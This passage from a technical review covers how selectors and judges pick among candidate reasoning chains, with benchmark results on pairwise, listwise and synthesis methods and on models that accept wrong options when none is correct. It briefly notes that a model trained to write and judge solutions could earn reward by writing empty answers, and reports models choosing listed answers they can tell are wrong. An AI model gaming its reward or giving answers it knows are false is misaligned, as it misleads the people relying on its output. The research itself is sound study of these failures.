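Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. A 9–3 win has a weight of 0.67, and a 6–5 win only 0.11. Later rounds match chains with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because the outcomes of those comparisons are the least certain.

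None of these tournaments can reject a pool. Guan and Du's judges may answer "no preference", for instance when both chains are wrong, but if all of them do, the system picks a winner at random. The limitation is mathematical as well as practical. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of comparisons, each candidate has a quality $u_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

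Lowering every $u$ by the same amount changes none of these probabilities, so a pool of excellent chains and a pool of very poor ones can produce the same tournament results. Singh and colleagues use a similar point to argue that separate scores have no reliable common scale. But a selector needs some absolute scale to recognise when even the winning chain is wrong.

For ranking alone, comparing candidates in pairs often works better than scoring each one separately. Singh and colleagues tested both methods on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, with 16 candidate programs per problem from GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy was 66.1% with separate scoring and 73.3% with pairwise comparison. In one case, the judge that scored programs separately gave 12 of the 16 full marks and chose one that was too slow. On 300 real software issues, with eight patches each from Gemini 2.5 Flash, taking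 the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, separate scoring solved 28.3%, and pairwise comparison solved 33.3%. Pairwise comparison used more calls in some of these tests, but it also did better when both methods used the same total number of calls.

Guan and Du's results suggest that the format matters less. They had GPT-5.2 write eight solutions per problem and GPT-5-mini judge them. Their method asks five narrow questions about each pair of solutions, on aspects such as logical soundness. They compared it with judging one solution at a time on the same five aspects, and with asking five times which solution in a pair is better overall. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and HLE is a multiple-choice subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The call counts follow from the design.

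| Selection method | Judge calls per pool | AIME | HMMT | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model | 8 | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% |
| Five aspects, one chain at a time | 40 | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% |
| General question, in pairs | 70 | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| Five aspects, in pairs | 70 | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |

Judging chains in pairs instead of separately, on the same aspects, gained 2 to 5 points. Replacing the general question with specific ones gained 4 to 13 points. Separate checks with specific questions beat pairwise comparison with a general question on all three tests. On HMMT, the full method led separate checks by only three problems out of 93, and the 95% interval for that lead includes zero, while the intervals for AIME and HLE exclude it.

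### Reading the whole pool at once

A listwise selector gets every chain in one prompt and returns the index of the best one. SCoT does this in a single forward pass, without writing anything first. Other systems let the selector reason before it chooses. Either way, one call is enough if all the chains fit in the prompt.

Weak models struggle to use a whole pool of chains. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave models not trained for the task five chains from a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a single chain was right 45.5% of the time and a vote 49.7%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that read all five chains scored 43.8% and a 3-billion-parameter one 28.7%, both worse than picking a chain at random. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model to 56.1%, out of a possible 59.7%. During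 that training the models cut their reasoning to almost nothing, and versions that answered immediately were only slightly worse. This gives some support to SCoT's quick choice, but only from small models after training.

Listwise choice can also perform worse than separate scoring when the selector is a stronger model. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) tests GPT-4o on customer-service tasks with software tools, using a system that generates five candidate actions and picks one. In two configurations, the agent's average success rates were 51.0% and 53.8% when the selector graded each action separately, and 47.3% and 52.5% when it chose directly from the list. Without selection, the agent succeeded 48.7% of the time.

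### GenSelect

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a selector can gain from reasoning over many candidates. The prompt tells the model to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between groups, eliminate solutions with clear errors and compare the rest. The model must end with the index of the best solution, and it has no None option. A selector given only drafts B to E from the pens problem would have to choose one even if it found the error in each.

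The selector reads a summary of each chain instead of the full trace. In early experiments, full traces brought no significant benefit, and they take up far more space. QwQ-32B, one of the two models in the study, has a context window of 40,960 tokens, which must hold both the prompt and the selector's reasoning. Reasoning models normally end with a short write-up that could serve as the summary, but for QwQ's chains, new summaries written by a second model worked modestly better. The summaries are meant to keep any backtracking and self-checks. Leaving an error such as "4 × 6 = 26" out of a summary would do little harm to a ranking, because the selector would still see that the final answers conflict. It could do more harm if only one answer remained and the selector had to decide whether it was right.

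Only about 16 candidates fit in one prompt, so GenSelect divides larger pools into groups, picks a winner from each group and then compares the winners. With groups of 16, a pool of 64 needs four calls for the groups and one for the final. A pairwise knockout needs 63 calls in six rounds. Toshniwal and colleagues tried groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6%. In this test, listwise choice was no more accurate than pairwise comparison, but it needed far fewer calls.

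The main comparison uses 256 competition problems and 64 chains per problem, written by QwQ-32B:

- A majority vote was right on 68.4%.
- A reward model with 72 billion parameters, used to weight the votes, reached 66.8%.
- QwQ's own yes-or-no verdicts on separate chains reached 69.1%.
- GenSelect, with QwQ as the selector, reached 72.1%. Running it eight times and voting over its choices raised this to 73.4%.
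- A perfect selector would have reached 85.2%.

The single run beat voting by nine or ten problems, and the repeated runs closed 30% of the gap between voting and perfect selection. The reward model's poor result is weaker evidence against reward models in general, because this one was trained on a different kind of solution.

Selection uses computation that could have gone into more drafts, so Toshniwal and colleagues compared a vote over 32 chains with 16 chains followed by 16 selection runs. QwQ scored 68.0% with the vote and 71.9% with selection, and the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 84.4% and 87.1%. With only eight runs in total, DeepSeek did marginally better when all eight were drafts. In this comparison, they count a drafting run and a selection run as equal and don't mention the computation needed for the summaries.

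In all these tests, each model judged its own chains, whereas a system with a small draft model uses a selector stronger than the drafter.

### Training a small model to select

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements and whether training a small selector could substitute for using a larger one. They took 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time and grouped its solutions into pools of 2 to 16 candidates. Before training, a program checked each candidate's answer against the key. The selector, another copy of Qwen3-1.7B, made 16 attempts at each pool. In each attempt, it reasoned, chose a candidate and received a reward if that candidate was correct. Training raised the probability of the rewarded attempts.

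The selector can only choose among the candidates, so they can be labeled in advance. If the model wrote a new solution instead, each output would need checking during training, which is slow for code that has to run against tests.

The results below are for pools of eight chains by Qwen3-1.7B.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single chain) | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
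| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| Untrained, 1.7 billion parameters | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Trained, 1.7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Perfect selection | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Training a selector helped about as much as using one nearly five times larger. But the trained selector beat voting by less than 2 points on each AIME set and by 11 on HMMT. Code was harder, and training a selector on programs raised its score on a coding benchmark only from 34.7% to 36.8%, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter selector reached 41.2%.

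Every training pool had to contain at least one correct candidate, and at most half of its candidates could be correct. Excluding all-wrong pools makes sense without a None option, because every choice from such a pool earns zero and the model learns nothing from it. But it also means the model isn't trained to reject every candidate. In principle, it would be simple to add that training by including all-wrong pools with a None label like the one in SCoT's training data.

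The evaluation included pools in which every chain was wrong, but it counted them as problems that no selector could get right. On HMMT 2025, with chains from Qwen3-8B, the trained selector scored 56.3% and perfect selection would have scored 56.7%, so the selector almost always found a correct chain when there was one. In the 43% of pools with no correct chain, it accepted a wrong one every time because it had no option to reject them all. The sample is small, but this result separates the ability to rank chains from the ability to reject them more clearly than any other result here.

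Singh and colleagues also left out of their training pairs in which both solutions were wrong, but for a different reason. Their model learns to write solutions and judge them at the same time. If it had been rewarded for spotting such pairs, it could have earned the reward by writing empty answers that were easy to mark as wrong.

### Choosing a chain or writing a new answer

A selector must return one of the candidates. Synthesis, also called generative aggregation, has a model read the candidates and write a new answer, which may copy one of them, combine several or agree with none. Zhao and colleagues train a model for this with a prompt that warns that "any, all, or none of these solutions are correct". Synthesis can therefore succeed on an all-wrong pool, but it can also replace a correct candidate with a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues express the balance as

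$$\text{correct answers}-\text{pools with a correct candidate}=N_{\text{recover}}-N_{\text{lose}}$$

where $N_{\text{recover}}$ counts all-wrong pools that end in a right answer and $N_{\text{lose}}$ counts pools with a correct candidate that end in a wrong one. In ReSolve, the draft model itself writes a new solution when its four chains disagree. It got 100 of 130 problems right on one set of pools and 99 on another. A vote got 91 and 92, and a perfect selector would have got 99 and 100. Synthesis thus did about as well as perfect selection, with recoveries and losses almost cancelling out.

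Models that synthesize an answer from several candidates often just copy one. Qi and colleagues' trained model was right on 79.2% of MATH problems, and on 75.6% it repeated an answer from a correct candidate. Inspection showed that in most of its apparent recoveries from wrong candidates, a candidate had the right answer in a format the program couldn't read.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) had Qwen3-4B either read four candidates and answer or, as a control, solve the same problem without seeing them. This distinguished recovery using the candidates from a second attempt at the problem.

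| Correct candidates among four | Majority vote | New answer after reading them | Fresh solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When one candidate was correct, synthesis did much better than voting. When two or more were correct, voting did better, though its lead could be due to chance, and it took no extra compute. When all four were wrong, the model did worse after reading them than without them. It also wrote much less, averaging about 1,700 tokens instead of 8,300, so it may have relied on the candidates instead of working the problem out. The result for four wrong candidates depends on about 20 problems where the two approaches differed.

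Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, found the same pattern with pools of eight wrong chains. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 71.7% by thinking alone and 32.9% after reading the chains. It scored 69.5% with their method, which briefly trains a small set of added weights on the chains before the model answers. Over ten benchmarks, however, the method trailed thinking alone by 4.5 points. Both sets of results support rejecting an all-wrong pool and starting afresh rather than trying to repair it. They probably overstate how often a fresh attempt succeeds, because both teams assembled the wrong chains deliberately, and naturally occurring all-wrong pools tend to come from harder problems.

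Synthesis may beat selection when a stronger model writes the answer. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had MiniMax-M2.5 search through eight attempts by the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash and write an answer. On one set of web-research questions, it got more right than perfect selection would have. They also used the same model to compare synthesis with picking a single attempt. Synthesis was much better for long reports, whose good parts were spread over several attempts, but selection was competitive for questions with short answers. *TRACE* (2026) likewise reports that a trained selector matched or beat synthesis by Qwen3-32B on search tasks with 16 attempts.

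Repeated rewriting can also lose correct candidates. Singh and colleagues found that when a model combined its programs over several rounds, the share of pools with at least one correct program kept falling. But discarding candidates too early also hurts results if the system can still improve them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that revises its draft proofs and scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Aggressive filtering threw out drafts that later led to correct proofs, so the final system used a simpler selection procedure.

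## Why a selector misses a correct chain

Even good selectors, such as GenSelect, miss correct chains in the pool. Some misses come from weak or biased comparison, and others from the selector making the same mistakes as the drafts.

### Good scores overall, poor ranking within a problem

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with correctness over a whole dataset. A judge can do well on that test just by recognising which problems are easy, but selection requires it to compare answers to the same problem.

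Suppose a judge scores four chains for each of two problems, one easy and one hard. Three chains are right on the easy problem, and the judge gives all four a score of 0.8. Only one is right on the hard problem, and the judge gives all four 0.3. Across the eight chains, the scores have a 0.5 correlation with correctness, but they don't help choose a chain for either problem.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg separates the two abilities by splitting each score into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the candidate:

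$$S_{x,i}=\mu_x+\varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here $S_{x,i}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for prompt $x$. The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations $\varepsilon_{x,i}$, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score can't change which one scores highest.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the judge achieved:

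$$\text{captured gain}=\frac{\text{judge's pick}-\text{random pick}}{\text{best candidate}-\text{random pick}}$$

The terms are average reference scores, and GPT-5 captured 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four answers.

Tied scores were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the choice between them was random. Averaging five scores per answer cut that share to 29% on a subset of 500 prompts, but breaking ties helps only if the small score differences reflect quality, and accuracy rose by only 3 points.

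A selector can detect differences when it compares answers directly that it misses when it scores them separately. In a test with 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer alone and 3.9% when it saw both together. The captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both gain figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had tied although their reference scores differed. When it saw both answers, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

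The benefit of pairwise judging is less clear for larger pools. With four candidates and an incomplete set of comparisons, it raised the captured gain from 20.7% to 51.3%. But in a smaller test that compared every pair, it did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the gain with pairwise judging and 26.2% with separate scoring on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts.

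For chat answers, 81% of the variation in reference scores was between prompts, so a judge could raise its overall correlation considerably by recognising good and bad prompts. Only 30% of the variation was between problems on a set of 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 solutions marked right or wrong. The overall and within-problem correlations were closer there, at 0.38 and 0.30, but the judge still captured only 30% of the possible gain. With four solutions per problem, it tied 37.0% of pairs. Some of those ties are harmless, since it doesn't matter which of two right solutions is selected.

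Stronger judges do much better. On 500 chat prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4% of the gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and captured 18.6%. Performance also depends on the candidates, which came from different models or instructions in the main test. A draft model's chains all come from one source and may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot on 24 prompts with four samples from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini captured 2.2% of the gain, but that is too few prompts for a reliable figure.

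Calibrating the scores doesn't improve the ranking, because a rescaling that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged. When Landesberg calibrated five judges this way, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the captured gain barely changed.

### Long traces with small flaws

A single bad step is easier to miss in a longer chain. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this with research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. A language model inserted one flaw into an existing trace or report, such as an invented finding or a repeated search, and left the rest unchanged. People checked the resulting 472 pairs of original and flawed versions. A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original strictly higher.

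The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with reasoning flaws, 54.5% of those with tool-use errors, and 47.5% of those with flawed reports. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53.0% of the tool-use pairs but only 19.3% of the reasoning pairs. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge can score below 50% without preferring the flawed versions. The judges rated traces in whole points from 1 to 5 on a few broad qualities, so one small flaw may often have left every rating unchanged.

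Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions instead of one. The drop was largest for traces and smaller for final reports, which are more compact. A judge that picks the original in 80% of single comparisons would pick it over five alternatives only 33% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real drop should be smaller, because a high score for the original counts in every comparison.

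Judges did better when they looked at one step at a time. On reasoning flaws, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. The improvement probably overstates what a selector would gain, because the judge received the edited step and didn't have to find it.

Correct and flawed drafts are probably easier to tell apart in mathematics than in these research traces, where a flaw often leaves the conclusion intact. A wrong mathematics chain usually ends in a different answer, and the selector can use that conflict to decide where to look, as with drafts A and D in the pens problem.

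### Order, length and the number of candidates

The order of the drafts in the prompt is unrelated to their quality, so a selector that favours a particular position adds noise to its choice. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some pairs were presumably about equal in quality, and a reversal matters little for those.

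A selector that scores candidates on a rubric can still be affected by order in the prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a seemingly cosmetic change in order within the rubric prompt changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge on average, the top-ranked response changed on at least 21% of prompts.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests fifteen judges on pairs of equally good answers and finds that some prefer the longer answer and others the shorter. A statistical correction for length and position helped most with strongly biased judges. But when it was applied to Claude Haiku, which mildly preferred short answers, the share of the best answers that the method recovered fell from 93% to 87%.

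A system can average out a position preference by shuffling the drafts and asking again. Shuffling doesn't remove a length preference, because a chain is equally long wherever it appears. Correcting for length is also risky with reasoning chains, because an unusually long draft may be one whose reasoning went wrong.

A bigger pool gives a biased selector more chances to pick a wrong chain. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists with exactly one right option and increased the number of wrong ones. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to about 9% with 640. Longer prompts explain little of this decline, since adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, without adding options, changed the accuracy of three models by less than 9 points.

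Position mattered more as the lists grew. With 160 diagnoses, the three models took 46% to 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere. At that size, splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points, as did combining the choices from several shuffled lists. Asking the model to reason first improved its accuracy but didn't stop it from falling as the lists grew.

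These results are only a rough guide to pools of chains. The diagnosis options averaged 116 tokens, far shorter than most reasoning chains, and every added option was wrong, whereas an extra draft may be the first correct one in the pool. The diagnosis results give little reason to worry about pools of five. Results for chains are mixed. GenSelect performed equally well with groups of 2 and 16, while SCoT's accuracy tended to fall when there were too many drafts.

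### Errors that the candidates share

Wrong drafts are most harmful when they agree, as C and E do in the pens problem, because a selector that treats agreement as evidence will favour their error.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) studied this on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The system collected up to 29 candidates per grid from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produced some candidates from text, some from images and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the reasoning in one prompt and picked their top two outputs. The system submitted the two outputs with the most points, because the benchmark allows two guesses.

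In one puzzle, 12 candidates gave one wrong output, 8 gave another, and only one gave the right output. The judges still found it. They identified a basic rule that the candidates shared, which was to stamp a pattern onto the grid, and a disagreement about what happens at the edge. The examples supported two readings of the edge equally well, so the judges used one guess for each. With a single guess, as in SCoT, they would have had to choose between them.

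Such rescues were uncommon. Of the 167 test grids, 144 had at least one correct candidate. The judges picked a correct output for 127 of these and missed it for 17. Taking the two most common outputs would have solved 120, so reading the reasoning gained a net 7 grids out of a possible 24. That is 29%, close to GenSelect's 30% on mathematics after repeated runs. The grid comparison comes from a single run.

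In several of the 17 misses, the judges sided with a wrong majority. One puzzle's examples show water flowing downward, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and a judge dismissed as outliers the few that accounted for them. Nothing in the examples showed how walls work, so the judge had no more evidence than the candidates did.

On easy grids, agreement was still strong evidence that an answer was correct. The system stopped after 8 candidates if they largely agreed. This happened on 37 grids, and 36 of the answers were right. On the remaining grid, every model applied a colour legend as it had worked in the examples, but the puzzle had inverted it.

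Different methods help because their errors overlap less. Among the 130 grids with a full set of candidates, only code found the answer to 7, only images to 6 and only text to 2. Five samples from one draft model lack this variety, so they are more likely to repeat a mistake.

### Errors that the selector shares with the drafts

GPT-5.2 wrote up to 21 of the 29 candidates in Land's system and also judged them. A selector that judges its own chains may accept a wrong one for the same reason it wrote it.

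Different judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. All the models judged essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria. For each decision model, the researchers took 84 of its most confident errors and checked how three language models had judged the same items.

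| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they account for each judge's general habits, such as strict grading. They measure how often a language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's, so using a larger judge helped little.

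These figures don't apply directly to reasoning chains. The study deliberately selected confident errors, and its "correct" labels were mostly human ratings, which leave more room for opinion than a mathematics answer does. On the tests with several raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of Jev's verdicts may have been defensible.

Evidence closer to SCoT comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who had models check each other's solutions on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. They measured how much more often a solution is right once a verifier has accepted it:

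$$\text{gain}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})-P(\text{correct})$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 78% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 18 points over the model alone. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 7 points.

For the recent reasoning models in the study, the gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own.

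SCoT's draft and target models both come from the DeepSeek-R1 series, in which larger verifiers often accepted more wrong solutions from related models. Lu and colleagues suggest that checking within a family adds little partly because the remaining errors have often already been missed by one check. DeepSeek models checked their own work in 73% of their solutions, and Qwen3 models did so in 96%.

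*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The comparison adjusts for how convincing each model's errors are and how lenient each verifier is, since a lenient verifier would accept many of its own errors anyway.

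The small size of the draft model has the opposite effect, because a weaker model's errors are easier to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which concerns difficult mathematics, all three verifiers found the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, easier to spot than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, so a small drafter's errors are also harder to catch when it comes from the selector's own family. None of these studies shows which effect is larger for a pair like SCoT's.

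Models from different families don't make all the same mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. That is far below the overlap between rubric judges, but the two tests measure different things. A model that would never write a particular error may still accept it after reading a fluent argument for it.

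A selector from another family is therefore a sensible choice, provided it judges about as well. In Land's tests, a panel of three GPT-5.2 judges did better than a mixed panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude Opus, apparently because GPT-5.2 was the strongest judge.

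## How models respond when every listed answer is wrong

When every draft is wrong and the selector still accepts one, it may be unable to solve the problem and so fail to detect the error, or it may accept the draft despite being able to solve the problem. These two failures are hard to tell apart in pools of long chains, so most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Researchers delete the correct option or replace it with "none of the above", and record whether the model still picks a wrong option.

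### The least incorrect option

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of the experiment. It replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was therefore correct whenever the original last option had been. The questions came mainly from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 example questions first didn't help. SCoT's untuned target had the same bias and never chose None.

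Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can choose among concrete options just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge each option on its own. The largest model had some ability to do this. When they asked it whether a single proposed answer was true, its probabilities were well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

For *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering), Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. When they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", GPT-4o chose the new option for 60% of the MMLU questions and Llama 3 70B for 23%. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but also 58% of the wrong ones,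 so it could choose the right answer from a list while also accepting several others as true.

Llama 3 8B was reportedly 99% as confident in the most tempting wrong option as in the right one. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because confidence in wrong options was calculated only from cases where the model had accepted one, which makes the two confidence levels look closer than they are.

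### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions and let them reason before answering. The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in the last condition but still fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Tam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students had similar trouble, with their average score falling from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct.

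The loss depended heavily on the subject. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and then notice that it isn't listed. An ethics question may have no answer to work out in advance, so the model has to judge the listed options.

The wording of the option also affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B was right on 32% of the questions when the option read "None of the above" but on only 13% when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini scored 48% and 38% with the same two wordings.

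*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used the same substitution on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private university-entrance exam. The models answered without a prompt to reason step by step. On average, they lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam (a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% loss). On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%.

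Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the drop as a sign that models rely on memorised answers, and the smaller drop on the private exam gives this some support. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, where random guessing would have scored about 25%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would have guessed and scored higher, so GPT-3.5-Turbo must have been avoiding "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models have learned that this option is seldom right.

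Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of those 68 questions correctly before the change and 57 after it. o3-mini dropped from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy runs from 3 to 19 percentage points.

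The clinician's check also suggests a problem with larger automatic studies, because deleting the labelled answer can leave another reasonable one. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking what an unborn animal is called at a certain stage. Without "a fetus" among the options, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They screened out such questions, mostly with a language model. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above", but that filter doesn't catch this problem, so part of their drop may come from questions that still had a defensible answer.

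### Seeing the error and answering anyway

A model may pick a wrong option because it is following the required format, not because it judges the option correct. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested this by giving models two wrong options and telling them to respond solely with A or B. They counted a response as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the right answer anyway.

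On simple additions, GPT-4o was right every time when one of the two options was correct. When both were wrong, it never rejected them, and a warning that the answer might be missing raised its success rate only to 0.9%. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from almost zero to 99%. Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the options with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time. A noun is obviously not the sum of two numbers, so these models were probably complying with the request to choose rather than miscalculating.

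Training to follow instructions seems a likely cause, but the evidence is mixed. With no warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for the version trained on human preferences. In the DeepSeekMath family, the version trained on instructions succeeded 12% of the time, and further training on human preferences raised this to 100%. The scoring may also unfairly favor base models, since a model that ignores the instruction and writes out the sum gets full credit.

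People also chose from the listed answers when all of them were wrong. In a parallel test, 14 of 50 participants missed all three trick questions, although nearly everyone did well on the ordinary ones.

### Testing on problems the model has already solved

Suppose a model has to choose among 5, 21 and 29 for the pens problem, where the right answer is 19, and it picks 29. It may have made the same mistake as draft C, in which case the choice is little evidence of whether it is willing to reject a list. But if the model has chosen 19 every time 19 was listed, an inability to solve the problem is unlikely to explain its choice. Testing a model on problems it has already answered correctly therefore separates a failure to solve from a failure to reject. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues used an early form of this test.

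Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, applied it to newer models. They took 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and removed 119 that had a wrong label or a second defensible answer, leaving 1,118. One discarded question listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options for a ratio.

Each model first answered the original questions three times. Kim and Jung then deleted the correct option and asked each question three more times. The model could choose one of the nine remaining options or reject them all by answering ABSTAIN. They told the model to reason first and included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." They also told it the scoring rule, which was 4 points for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN. Because the correct option was gone, ABSTAIN was always the best response.

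The fourth column below covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three original runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Questions solved in all three runs | Wrong option chosen on those questions | Wrong option chosen on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 1,080 | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 1,051 | 19.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 1,025 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
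| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 1,068 | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 847 | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 726 | 45.5% | 52.2% |

Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from not rejecting wrong options, rather than from being unable to solve the problem. The rates imply that it chose a wrong option about 130 times per run, about 110 of them on problems it had reliably solved. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 on the original questions but accepted wrong options nearly twice as often.

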